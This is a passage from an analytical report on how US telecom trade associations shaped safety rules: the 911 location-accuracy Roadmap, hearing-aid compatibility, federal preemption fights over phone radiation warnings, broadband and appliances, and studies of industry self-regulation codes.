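The FCC's proposal and final rule both required a position within 50 metres. The Roadmap counted any call located by satellite, as well as calls located by other technology that could place a caller within 50 metres.

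Critics objected most to counting indoor and outdoor calls together. FindMe911, a campaign for stricter rules, estimated that 64% of wireless 911 calls came from indoors. A carrier that located every outdoor call could then meet the 40% target by locating only about 6% of indoor calls (4 of every 64). The FCC had proposed requiring 67% indoors. CTIA replied that there were too many indoor calls for carriers to hide poor indoor results. This is more convincing for the later targets, because reaching 80% overall would require locating at least 69% of indoor calls. TCS, a location technology company, pointed out that carriers can't tell which calls come from indoors.

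NASNA, a party to the 1996 deal, did not sign this one, and neither did police, firefighters, disability groups or smaller carriers. Urgent Communications' *Public-safety groups split on carrier location-accuracy accord for indoor 911 calls* reported the division that November. The Associated Firefighters of Illinois said the timetable was too slow. TDI, which represents deaf and hard-of-hearing people, wanted the deal to supplement the FCC's rules rather than replace them. TruePosition, NextNav and Polaris Wireless also criticized it, but they sold location technology and stood to gain from a stricter rule.

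The carriers amended the Roadmap eight days before the FCC voted, according to Urgent Communications' *Nationwide wireless carriers alter proposed roadmap to improve location accuracy*. They extended the later targets to all wireless calls, lowered the five-year figure to 60% and offered to send air-pressure readings from phones with a barometer. The FCC kept most of this but raised the five-year figure to 70%. In *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2015), the agency acknowledged that the critics had legitimate concerns and added its own "backstop" requirements.

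### What the carriers delivered

The Roadmap's main promise was a "dispatchable location", meaning a street address with a floor and apartment number. Carriers were to build a national database of Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth beacons and their addresses. A phone dialling 911 would report which devices it could detect, and the carrier would look up their addresses. A carrier relying on this method needed one registered device for every four people in a market.

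That depended on people who were not party to the agreement, such as the owners of the routers. Police chiefs had doubted that it was feasible, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had criticised the database at length. In February 2020 the database company told the FCC, in a letter co-signed by CTIA's chief technology officer, that it had stopped work. The carriers blamed testing problems and a lack of participation by others.

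The height requirement therefore became more important. In August 2018 CTIA proposed an accuracy of 5 metres for 80% of calls. Floors are about 3 metres apart, so an error that large could send a fire crew one or two floors off. The FCC chose 3 metres instead. According to iCERT, an association of emergency technology companies, CTIA proposed a different framework in June 2020. The three largest carriers asked for a weaker standard or more time. The FCC refused and added a nationwide deadline of April 2025, with an extra year for smaller carriers (FCC (2020)).

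The pandemic then stopped testing inside buildings, and AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon asked to be excused from the April 2021 deadline for the 25 largest markets. After an investigation, each company agreed to pay $100,000, start sending height data nationwide within seven days and meet the standard by April 2022. The pandemic was a fair reason for delaying the tests, but a weaker one for not sending data that the carriers could provide so quickly.

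All three carriers certified in June 2022 that they met the 3-metre standard. The public cannot check this because the carriers filed their test results confidentially. According to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025), the carriers also averaged the results across cities, suburbs and rural areas, weighted by where 911 calls come from. If 70% of calls came from suburbs, where the technology passed 85% of the time, and 30% came from dense cities, where it passed 70% of the time, the average would be 80.5%. That would meet the standard even though the technology fell well short in dense cities, which have the most tall buildings.

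Data from real calls can't fill this gap, because carriers report which technology located each call in six cities but not how far off the location was. The reports do show a large improvement in location technology. Apple and Google developed systems that combine satellite signals with Wi-Fi and the phone's own sensors, and the share of wireless 911 calls located this way rose from 17% in 2017 to 80% in 2022.

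Carriers still rarely deliver the address promised in the Roadmap. They did so for about 0.9% of wireless 911 calls in 2023 and part of 2024. The height data is also hard to use, because carriers report height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. If a phone is at 1,630 metres on that scale and the ground below it is at 1,600, the caller is 30 metres up, or about ten floors. The government publishes free terrain maps, but APCO says few call centres have the resources to use the height data.

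In March 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers do this conversion themselves and pass the accuracy test separately in each type of area. It also proposed giving the call-centre associations fuller access to test results. The comment period closed that July, and the FCC does not seem to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026.

### Hearing-aid compatible phones

A digital phone's radio signals can make a hearing aid buzz. Manufacturers can reduce this interference and make the phone work with a telecoil, a small coil in many hearing aids that picks up sound magnetically instead of through the microphone. The Hearing Aid Compatibility Act of 1988 required nearly all telephones to work with hearing aids but exempted mobile phones. Corded phones came under Part 68, the FCC's rules for equipment that plugs into the telephone network. Congress told the FCC to review the mobile phone exemption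 periodically and to limit it if compatible phones were feasible and would still sell.

In 2003 the FCC partly lifted the exemption and set a target for half of all models to limit interference by February 2008. It then reduced the manufacturers' share to a third, while carriers generally had to offer half their models, or a fixed number, in versions that limited interference.

In November 2014 the FCC asked about requiring every phone model to meet its hearing aid compatibility rules. TIA (2015), which represents manufacturers, argued in June that a higher percentage was "not likely to address the real problems users are experiencing". It had a point, since the percentage of compliant models does not measure how well people hear. TIA also said that manufacturers planned to ask users about those problems at the Hearing Loss Association of America's convention that week.

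TIA, CTIA and the Competitive Carriers Association then sent the FCC their own alternative. In their letter, Reid, Bergmann and Thompson acknowledged that the Hearing Loss Association supported the requirement for all phones, and promised to keep seeking consensus.

On 12 November 2015, the same three trade associations reached an agreement on hearing aid compatibility with the Hearing Loss Association, TDI and the National Association of the Deaf, according to TIA's *Wireless Industry and Accessibility Advocates Reach Consensus on Enhanced Hearing Aid Compatibility* (2015). They proposed that 66% of phone models should comply within two years, 85% within five and all of them within eight, if the FCC found this achievable.

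The FCC called the two sides "best positioned to craft a regime that ensures full accessibility", and in 2016 it made the 66% and 85% targets for hearing aid compatibility binding. It postponed the decision on a 100% target until 2024, according to *FCC Adopts New Wireless Hearing Aid Compatibility Benchmarks* (2016). A task force would study whether that target was achievable, and one commissioner said in a statement published by the FCC (2016) that the "real work" would begin then. This arrangement could have let the industry avoid the 100% target, but the FCC made its decision on time.

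In October 2024 the FCC's commissioners voted unanimously to require every handset model to be compatible with hearing aids. All models must limit interference, 85% must work with telecoils, and 15% must connect by Bluetooth, according to *FCC Adopts R&O Requiring 100% HAC* (2024) by TLP, a telecommunications law firm. Manufacturers got about two years to comply, and small carriers have until June 2028, according to TLP's *FCC Publishes 100% HAC R&O in Fed. Reg* (2024). Older compatible models can stay on sale for a while because they tend to be cheaper, according to the FCC's *Achieving 100% Wireless Handset Model Hearing Aid Compatibility* (2024). Some parts of the order could not take effect until the White House budget office approved their paperwork, and the FCC was still seeking that approval in January 2026.

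### Why the hearing-aid deal held up better

The most convincing explanation is how the FCC measured compliance. A laboratory tests a phone model for hearing-aid compatibility before sale, and the result applies to every unit. Anyone with a list of a company's models can work out the percentage that are compatible. The accuracy of a 911 location, however, depends on the building, the phone and the network, so a carrier can report its test results truthfully while callers in tall buildings are located much less accurately.

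Volume control is a useful comparison because it involves the same phones, the same agency and some of the same associations. The FCC added a volume requirement in 2017, but in September 2023 it had to adopt a temporary standard under a waiver. In July 2025, CTIA asked to extend the waiver while TIA worked on a permanent standard, according to the FCC (2025). This part of the hearing-aid rules was delayed when the industry lacked a settled test, much as the 911 rules were.

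The choice of negotiators also mattered, although both deals included groups with a real interest in better results. The Hearing Loss Association supported a rule for all phones and represented the people who would use them. APCO and NENA represent the staff who answer 911 calls, who wanted an address more than map coordinates. That may be why the two associations accepted a deal that depended so heavily on the database.

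More importantly, Apple and Google did not sign the Roadmap, yet their software came to locate most callers. Building owners controlled many of the devices the database needed. A deal is more likely to work when the people who sign it can carry it out, as in the hearing-aid talks, where TIA represented the companies that would have to redesign the phones.

Cost explains part of the gap. A manufacturer can spread the cost of redesigning a model over every unit it sells, whereas a national address database needs constant updating and thousands of call centres need equipment to use it. But cost doesn't explain why the FCC left call centres to convert the height figures, since carriers could do it once for everyone at far lower cost. Nor does it explain the confidential test results, since publishing them would cost very little.

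Both agreements were backed by regulatory power. If the hearing-aid talks had failed, the FCC could still have narrowed the exemption under the 1988 Act. When the 911 database collapsed, the height requirement remained in force, so carriers still had to give call centres an accurate height as well as raw air-pressure readings. This saved part of the Roadmap, but the penalties for missing the requirement were small. DISH began offering a new voice service in January 2023 without the required height technology and did not certify that it complied until April 2024. It settled for $100,000, the same amount that AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon had each paid, which gives a large carrier little reason to hurry.

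## Federal preemption of state and local safety rules

The hearing-aid and 911 deals became national rules. A state or city that finds a national rule too weak can try to add its own, as California did when it required 72 hours of backup power at cell sites. Trade associations often sue, arguing that federal law preempts the state or local rule. Whether a win for the association makes anyone less safe depends largely on what federal protection remains. In the cases that follow, that protection ranged from a numerical limit with a laboratory test to almost nothing.

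### Express preemption: carriers and antennas

Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute. Lawyers call this express preemption, and disputes over it are usually about what the statute's words cover.

In 1993 Congress barred states from regulating wireless companies' rates and entry into the market, but let them regulate the "other terms and conditions" of service. Connecticut asked to keep control of some cellular rates, and the FCC refused in 1995, saying that Congress wanted a national policy rather than one "balkanized state-by-state". Competition between carriers was the main replacement for state price controls. The exception for other terms matters more for safety. CTIA argued that federal law preempted California's backup power rule, but a backup power requirement is hard to classify as rate regulation, and the rule is still in force.

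Under the 1996 Telecommunications Act, a state or local government may not restrict the siting of a wireless antenna because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions, as long as the antenna complies with the FCC's limits. If a town council refuses permission for a mast near a school because residents say it will cause cancer, the carrier can sue, and it has to show only that the council acted because of radiation and that the mast would meet the limits. The council can't defend itself with a study of health effects, even a good one. It could still refuse the mast for being too tall for the street, so a council that worries about radiation has a reason to cite the mast's height or appearance instead.

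The residents are still protected by a federal limit that an engineer can check with a meter. But the FCC set that limit in 1996, and no town can act on newer evidence while the agency decides whether to change it.

In September 2018, the FCC used other parts of the law to preempt many local fees for putting small 5G antennas on streets and utility poles, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). More than 50 local governments, associations and utilities, along with some wireless carriers, challenged this order and two related ones. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of the fee order in 2020. Under that order, cities lost money and bargaining power more than any safety rule.

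### Conflict preemption: injury suits over phone radiation

Federal law can also override a conflicting state law without a clause that says so. Occasionally the conflict is that a company cannot obey both laws. Far more often, the dispute is about whether the state law obstructs what Congress wanted, which leaves judges much more room to disagree.

A lawsuit about headsets illustrates the preemption argument. In April 2001 Francis Farina sued phone makers and carriers on behalf of Pennsylvania phone users who had not fallen ill. He argued that phones were unsafe to hold against the head, that selling them as safe broke Pennsylvania law, and that the companies should supply headsets. All phones on sale had to meet the FCC's exposure limit, but no statute expressly protected companies that met it from such claims.

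In *Farina v. Nokia, Inc.* (2010), Judge Anthony Scirica, writing for the Third Circuit, nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the case. Congress had told the FCC both to protect people from harmful emissions and to promote an efficient national network. These aims conflict, because a phone with stronger emissions generally has a longer range, and the FCC set its limit to balance them. To rule for Farina, a jury would have had to find that a phone within the limit was still unsafe. That would have upset the balance, and a jury in another state might have decided differently. Farina wanted only headsets, but this made no difference because, as Scirica wrote in a passage that Courthouse News quotes, a jury decides whether the phones are unsafe and doesn't prescribe a remedy.

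Other courts had disagreed. Farina's case began alongside similar suits from Maryland, New York, Georgia and Louisiana, and in 2003 a federal judge dismissed all five as preempted. Two years later the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision, as JURIST's *Ruling reviving cell phone radiation suits* (2005) reports. It held that federal law did not preempt the Louisiana claims and sent the other four cases back to state courts. In 2009 the District of Columbia's own appeals court blocked some claims and allowed others.

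The disagreement is about whether the FCC's limit is a minimum, which lets juries hold phone makers to a stricter standard, or a compromise, which any stricter verdict would partly undo. The FCC's history supports the second reading, since the agency says it weighed the needs of the network when it set the limit. But the FCC has also acknowledged that it has no expertise of its own in setting health standards, which makes it an odd body to have the final say on whether a phone is safe.

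*Cohen v. Apple* was a harder case because the customers alleged that iPhones exceeded the FCC's limits. The FCC filed in support of Apple in April 2020 (Eggerton, *FCC to Berkeley*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief* (2021) that FCC certification preempts state injury claims. Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that the part of the Communications Act the trial judge relied on gives the FCC no authority over health, and that the 1996 Act expressly rules out implied preemption. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with Apple, holding that the claims were an obstacle to federal policy. The customers unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement among the lower courts.

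Farina had wanted a stricter standard than the federal one, but Apple's customers said the company had broken the federal standard itself. Letting people sue over a breach of the FCC's own limit would not by itself create a different limit in each state. The best defence of the ruling is that a phone can meet the limit when tested with a gap between it and the body but exceed it when tested against the skin, so a jury that preferred the second test would in effect be writing a new rule.

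The ruling leaves customers with the FCC's certification system and its limited checks after sale. Since the human evidence on phone radiation is mostly reassuring, the loss of these suits has probably done little harm to health. But it makes companies' internal research harder to obtain. A lawsuit is one of the few ways to force companies to hand that research over, and judges who dismiss complaints as preempted usually do so before that happens.

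### San Francisco's poster

A warning law burdens a manufacturer less than an injury verdict does because it doesn't require a change to the product. In 2010 San Francisco ordered phone shops to post each model's specific absorption rate, the measure of radiofrequency exposure that the FCC limits. CTIA sued, arguing that federal law preempted the ordinance.

The city said it had taken its advice to phone users directly from the FCC's website. After CTIA sued, the FCC revised its fact sheet, which left the city without its best source. The agency removed a suggestion that buyers could choose a phone with a lower rate, said the rate was not useful for comparing phones, and added that it did not endorse the need for the precautions it described. Judge William Alsup recounted this sequence in his October 2011 order but did not say that the lawsuit caused the change.

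San Francisco amended the ordinance in July 2011, dropping the absorption rates and the word "radiation". Shops now had to hang a poster on which red and yellow circles spread from a phone into the head and hip of a human silhouette. They also had to put stickers on their display materials and give every buyer a fact sheet, which recommended, among other things, that children use phones less. Fines were up to $100 for a first violation and rose to $500 for repeated violations.

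Alsup rejected the preemption argument. He wrote that the FCC had never found phones absolutely safe and that nothing in federal law barred a city from requiring disclosures. He said Farina's case was different because San Francisco was neither setting an emission standard nor holding anyone liable for phones that met the FCC's.

The ordinance failed on free speech grounds instead. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information but has much less power to make it deliver the government's opinions. San Francisco relied on the World Health Organization's classification of radio waves as possibly carcinogenic. Alsup pointed out that this category then had 267 entries, including coffee and pickled vegetables, and that the organization had cleared only one of the more than 900 substances it had classified.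 He blocked the poster and the stickers but allowed a corrected fact sheet.

In September 2012 the Ninth Circuit blocked the fact sheet too. The court reasoned that the sheet's advice on reducing exposure could lead customers to think the city considered phones dangerous, although the FCC considered phones within its limits safe and the city conceded that there was no evidence that phones cause cancer. San Francisco gave up the ordinance in a settlement in May 2013. According to *San Francisco Abandons Unconstitutional Cell Phone Ordinance in Settlement with Wireless Industry* (2013), a press release from CTIA's law firm, Wiley Rein, the settlement saved taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees. Costs of that size could discourage other cities from passing warning laws.

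The ordinance stated San Francisco's precautionary policy that a government should not wait for scientific proof of harm before informing the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the appeals court to reject this reasoning and require evidence of a real harm before a government compels speech. That demand is fair for an alarming poster, but it is harder to meet for an illness that takes decades to appear, because proof would come only after millions of people had been exposed. A notice in a shop is one of the least burdensome steps a government can take in the meantime.

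### Berkeley's notice

Berkeley based its 2015 notice on existing FCC guidance, which required manufacturers to state in the manual the minimum distance to keep a phone from the body. Apple's manual for the iPhone 3G, for example, warned that exposure might exceed the FCC's guidelines if the phone was less than 15 millimetres from the body, such as in a pocket. Laboratories had generally tested phones 10 to 15 millimetres from the body because people used to wear them in holsters, but the city found that most people now kept them in pockets.

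Berkeley wanted shops to give buyers the same information at the counter. The notice said that the federal government requires phones to meet exposure guidelines "to assure safety", and warned that anyone who carried a connected phone in a pocket or bra might exceed them. It referred buyers to the manual for how to use the phone safely. Shops could comply by displaying one letter-sized poster or giving out a smaller handout, and could add their own comments.

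The first version also said the potential risk was greater for children. Judge Edward Chen held that federal law preempted that sentence, and the city deleted it in December 2015. He then refused to block the rest, and CTIA appealed.

The Ninth Circuit upheld Chen's refusal in *CTIA Wireless Ass'n v. City of Berkeley* (2017). The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2018 and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it, because the Court had just struck down California's requirement that clinics give notices about abortion services. In July 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Berkeley again, 2–1.

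CTIA argued that the notice was inflammatory, partly because it used the word "radiation". Judge William Fletcher found each sentence literally true and noted that the FCC used the same word. CTIA had produced no evidence that sales had fallen or that any shop had felt the need to add an explanation. On preemption, he held that the notice reinforced federal law by directing people to information the FCC already required manufacturers to provide. CTIA's lawyers had conceded in the lower court that the FCC required those disclosures. When they denied it in their final brief on appeal, he ruled that the argument came too late and was also wrong.

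Judge Michelle Friedland agreed with him about preemption but dissented on free speech. She wrote that customers would read the notice as a whole and conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe. Berkeley had not tried to prove that it is. The FCC sets its exposure limit about 50 times below the level that harmed laboratory animals, and it regards some exposure above the limit as safe.

Friedland's account of how people read is more realistic than Fletcher's. But the iPhone manual implies much the same thing, and CTIA had not sued the FCC over the contents of manuals. The main difference is that customers would actually see Berkeley's notice. A survey in the court record found that most people did not know the tests assumed a gap between phone and body.

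On 9 December 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear CTIA's appeal. This was not a ruling on the merits, although the Berkeley High Jacket, a school newspaper, reported that the Court had officially approved the law. The same month, the FCC closed the inquiry into its limits, relying on their large safety margin. This gave CTIA a better argument, which it used to ask Chen for judgment.

In June 2020 the Justice Department gave Chen a letter from the FCC's general counsel, Thomas Johnson. Johnson wrote that the notice "inaccurately suggests that cell phones are unsafe" and could "overwarn" consumers, according to the Free State Foundation (2020), a think tank that agreed with him. The FCC argued that its website and the manuals already gave people enough information.

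Chen ruled for CTIA on 17 September 2020. He accepted that the notice might be literally true and not misleading, as Courthouse News reports, but held that it could still overwarn. He reasoned that the FCC had to balance safety against industry growth and could properly conclude that Berkeley's wording interfered with that balance. He did not rule on the free speech argument. CTIA's president, Meredith Attwell Baker, called the decision "an extremely important victory for American consumers", according to Wireless Estimator's *After five-year legal battle, Berkeley must end extra radiation warning requirement*.

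The FCC changed its stated position between the two rulings, while the notice stayed the same. No one had shown how Berkeley's customers understood the notice, so the judge was deferring to the agency's prediction. Overwarning is still a real problem, because people who see warnings about trivial risks stop reading warnings. Ajit Pai, who chaired the FCC at the time, now heads CTIA, but this is weak evidence of capture because the agency's view of phone safety predated his chairmanship.

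Eleven months after Chen's ruling, the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had not adequately explained why its exposure limits and test distances protected people. The FCC's reasoning had made Berkeley's notice seem unnecessary, and even after the decision, the exposure limit and the manuals remained in place of the notice.

### Broadband: an agency without authority

The FCC could override Berkeley's cell phone warning ordinance because it regulates phone emissions. Its attempt to override state broadband rules failed because it had just said it lacked the power to regulate broadband in the same way.

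Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow lawful traffic or charge websites for priority. The FCC had been able to impose net neutrality rules because it classified broadband as a telecommunications service. In a 2018 order, it repealed the rules and reclassified broadband as an information service, over which it has much less power. The order also barred states from adopting any rule that the FCC had repealed or chosen not to impose.

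In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit let most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules stand but struck down the ban on state rules. The court reasoned that an agency without the authority to regulate something generally cannot stop states from regulating it. It also told the FCC to reconsider how the repeal would affect public safety, because the agency had neglected the issue.

California passed a net neutrality law in 2018. Four associations sued to block it: CTIA, USTelecom, the cable industry's NCTA, and ACA Connects, which represents smaller cable companies. They argued that the law conflicted with the FCC's policy of light regulation. Law professors replied in the *Professors of Communication Law Amicus Brief* (2021) that an agency's preference for deregulation does not preempt state law. The associations lost in the trial court in February 2021 and in the Ninth Circuit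 in January 2022. According to Communications Daily's *9th Circuit* (2022), Judge Mary Schroeder held that a federal agency can preempt state rules only by using its own regulatory power, which the FCC had given up when it reclassified broadband.

The associations had a practical point, since an internet provider can't easily run its network differently on each side of a state border. But they were asking for hardly any rules at either the state or federal level. If the courts had struck down California's law, its residents would have had little more than a federal requirement that providers disclose their practices, plus general consumer protection and antitrust law. Congress could choose that outcome by statute, but an agency can't produce it by giving up its own power to regulate.

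The associations' defeat also helps explain why some industries accept federal regulation. Without a federal rule, or at least a federal power to make one, a company has much less protection against fifty state rules.

### Appliances: preemption in exchange for a standard

In the 1980s, home appliance makers accepted federal energy standards in exchange for limits on the states' power to set their own. California and several other states had already limited the energy that refrigerators and other appliances could use, and more states were likely to follow. The makers wanted a single standard, while environmental groups wanted standards in the states that had none. The two sides negotiated a bill. President Reagan rejected it in 1986 but signed a very similar one, the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act, in 1987. The act regulates energy use rather than safety, but it is a good test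 of trading state power for a federal standard.

Congress wrote the first limits for many products into the Act itself, so consumers did not have to rely on an agency to set them later. It also gave the Energy Department deadlines for updating the limits. In return, states lost the power to set their own limits for covered products, unless the department granted a waiver.

The bargain's limits on state standards worked better than its schedule for updating federal ones. GAO reported in 2007 that the Energy Department had missed all 34 of the deadlines that had come due, in some cases by more than a decade. While the department was late, states generally couldn't tighten the standards themselves. New refrigerators use far less electricity than those of the 1970s, but the improvement began while states were still setting the standards, so the federal law accounts for only part of it.

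The preemption clause also covered more than refrigerators. Berkeley banned gas pipes in new buildings in 2019, and the California Restaurant Association sued. The federal statute expressly preempts local rules on the "energy use" of the appliances it covers. The city argued that it was regulating buildings, not appliances. The restaurants argued that a stove with no gas pipe can use no gas, so the ordinance set the stove's energy use at zero.

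The Ninth Circuit agreed with the restaurants in April 2023 and declined to rehear the case the following January. Berkeley repealed the ordinance in May 2024, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Federal efficiency standards stayed in force, but they limit how much gas a stove wastes and don't determine whether a new building has gas. The California Restaurant Association, which represents people who cook on appliances rather than the firms that make them, had used a clause that came from the makers' bargain against a different kind of rule.

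### The product safety act's narrower clause

The preemption clause in the Consumer Product Safety Act makes a similar trade, one hazard at a time. If the CPSC issued a rule on battery fires in scooters, a state could no longer require a different fire test, but it could still regulate the brakes. A state can ask the agency for an exemption if its rule would protect people significantly better without unduly burdening interstate commerce.

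A voluntary standard does not preempt state law, so states could still set stricter requirements when the CPSC dropped its television rule in favour of UL's flammability test. New York City could ban uncertified e-bike batteries in 2023 partly because no CPSC standard covered that risk. An association that persuades the agency to rely on a private standard therefore gives up federal protection from stricter state rules. Industry also goes without that protection when the agency withdraws a proposed rule, as it did with several in 2025.

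Congress also let state attorneys general sue to enforce many of the CPSC's rules. This addresses the main worry about fifty different standards, since the states enforce the federal one. Apple's customers had no comparable way to enforce the FCC's limit.

The clause can still leave people worse off if the federal rule is weak, because a state then has to persuade the agency that wrote the rule to grant an exemption. But the Act displaces a state requirement only where a federal one exists, which was not true in the broadband case.

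### Uniform rules or state experiments

Industry groups make much the same case for uniform rules in debates over phones, broadband and, more recently, state AI laws. They argue that separate rules cost too much, hurt small firms most, and may impose contradictory duties on companies.

There is good evidence that differing state rules raise the cost of hardware. A manufacturer that faced ten exposure limits would have to build several versions of a phone or design every phone for the strictest state. When the FCC overrode state restrictions on telephone equipment in the 1970s and registered equipment under one national test, customers eventually got many suppliers and very cheap telephones. The evidence is much weaker for notices. Berkeley required only a one-page notice from each shop, and CTIA could not show that it had cost anyone a sale.

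Differing state rules are harder on small firms, because learning a rule costs a company with ten thousand customers roughly as much as one with ten million. The FCC estimated that its disaster roaming rule would cost each small carrier $15,000 to set up, and the carriers' associations thought that far too low. If three states each wrote a different version, a small carrier operating in all three might pay about $45,000 by the FCC's figure, an amount that would matter little to AT&T. An exemption or a longer deadline for small firms would address much of this problem without removing the state rules.

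The claim that companies would face contradictory duties is the weakest part of the argument for preemption, at least in these cases. None of the radiation or broadband decisions depended on a company being unable to obey both governments. Minnesota and California passed different phone lock laws in the same year, and a phone that met California's stricter version would also have met Minnesota's. The strictest large state tends to set the standard for everyone. Buyers elsewhere then pay for a rule they had no vote on. That is a reasonable objection, but a small one when the rule requires something as inexpensive as a set-up screen.

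State and local governments have often found or acted on a hazard first. Suffolk County's survey of televisions in people's homes found X-ray leaks that the industry's tests under normal conditions had missed. California required phones to prompt owners to turn on the anti-theft lock, and it acted on backup power after the FCC had failed to. California also set appliance limits before the federal government did, which gave manufacturers a reason to negotiate.

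These are good arguments for letting states go first, but weaker ones for leaving every rule in place forever. An experiment is useful to other states only if someone measures the result. Because New York counted its battery deaths and fires, we can tell that the sales ban was probably not the main reason deaths fell. Nobody seems to have checked whether Berkeley's notice led anyone to stop carrying a phone in a pocket. States can also cite safety to protect something else, as North Carolina did when it restricted customers' telephones to preserve the subsidy for local service.

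The case for preemption also depends on the kind of rule. A phone is the same in every state, so there is a strong case for a single national emission limit, provided that someone keeps it up to date. Cell sites stay in one place and need different amounts of backup power, so a battery sized for a Californian fire zone may be wasteful in a city where the power rarely fails for more than an hour. Carriers already design each site for its terrain, so a state backup power requirement adds less to their costs than making a different phone for each state would add to a manufacturer's.

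## Which association tactics weakened safety and which strengthened it

Each case so far concerns one product and a fairly small group of companies, so it is hard to separate an association's effect from other changes at the time. Researchers studying other industries have compared thousands of factories or dozens of federal rules. Their results don't apply directly to phones or batteries, but they give a better idea of what associations usually achieve.

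### The chemical industry's code

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe.

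Every member had to accept the code, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and emergency planning but set no emission targets. Companies graded their own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade it never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other firms using the emissions reports that factories file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how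 far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Members were typically large, well-known firms that polluted more than similar companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but members improved no faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's estimates members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant after they allowed for fixed differences between firms. The safest reading is that joining the programme had no effect on a firm's emissions. The code could still have helped indirectly, since King and Lenox suggest it may have drawn attention to companies that had not joined.

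Later studies of the same programme reached both harsher and more favourable conclusions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from any other differences between firms that joined and those that didn't, they used factors that affected membership but should not have affected pollution directly. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

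The same pair found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that the code cut members' accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a cut of only 0.66, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The first method also gave a drop of 5.75 per 100 plants for a narrower group of accidents, those involving process safety or breaches of the code. The first method's figures imply starting rates of 4.3 for all accidents and 6.7 for the narrower group, which can't both be right for the same plants, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

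A plausible explanation for the different results is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. A code that spreads good practice helps firms do what is already in their interest, but it does much less when the benefit goes to someone else.

From 2005 the association required members to get certified by an outside body. This should have helped if self-grading was the main weakness, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.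 Serious accidents are rare, so their data could have missed a modest improvement, but that explanation fits the emissions result less well. Certification likely did little for emissions partly because certifiers audit a company's management system, and a company with a well-organized system can still pollute heavily.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% and nitrogen oxides by 19% from 2017 levels, while hazardous air pollutants rose by 2% as more facilities reported them. Without the same figures for non-members, we can't tell how much of this Responsible Care caused.

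Responsible Care did help its members in another way. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the programme began. Investors may have had good reason to think the other firms were safer, or the programme may only have improved the industry's image. The pollution results make the second explanation hard to rule out.

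### Enforcement and the decision to self-regulate

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records, which most needed to change, were significantly less likely to follow through.

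They also found that facilities kept their promises more often when they made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This complicates the case for a regulatory backstop. A company that signs up freely may be more committed than one that signs up only to escape a penalty and may then do the minimum. But the two groups are also different kinds of company, and the freely made promises still worked best under heavy surveillance. Frequent inspection therefore seems a better backstop than threatening an individual firm as it signs.

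King reached a similar view about outside pressure in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from campaign groups, check compliance impartially, and give members a forum for changing the rules. King and Lenox's favourite contrast with Responsible Care is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own plant inspection body. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute had a few dozen members at most, little price competition among them, and a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

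### Private and public standards compared

In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) examined four hazards for which both a private body and a federal agency had written a standard. He called a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence of real benefits and the costs were not far out of proportion to them.

| Hazard | Private standard | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevator explosions | Too lax | Reasonable |
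| Aircraft cabin fires | Too strict | Too strict |
| Woodstoves | Reasonable | Too strict |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable | Reasonable |

Cheit concluded that neither government agencies nor private bodies were clearly better, though agencies were more likely to be too strict and private bodies too lax. The private grain elevator standard applied only to newly built elevators, at most a few percent of the total, and was vague about removing explosive dust because the committee thought cleaning was up to managers. The aircraft committee, full of fire safety engineers, asked for more extinguishers than the government did and never discussed the cost.

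The important safety device for heaters was a sensor that detects low oxygen. One company was already selling it, but the private committee thought it was unproven and left it optional. The CPSC required it, and the private standard then did too. Cheit thought the federal heater rule was probably the best of the eight standards.

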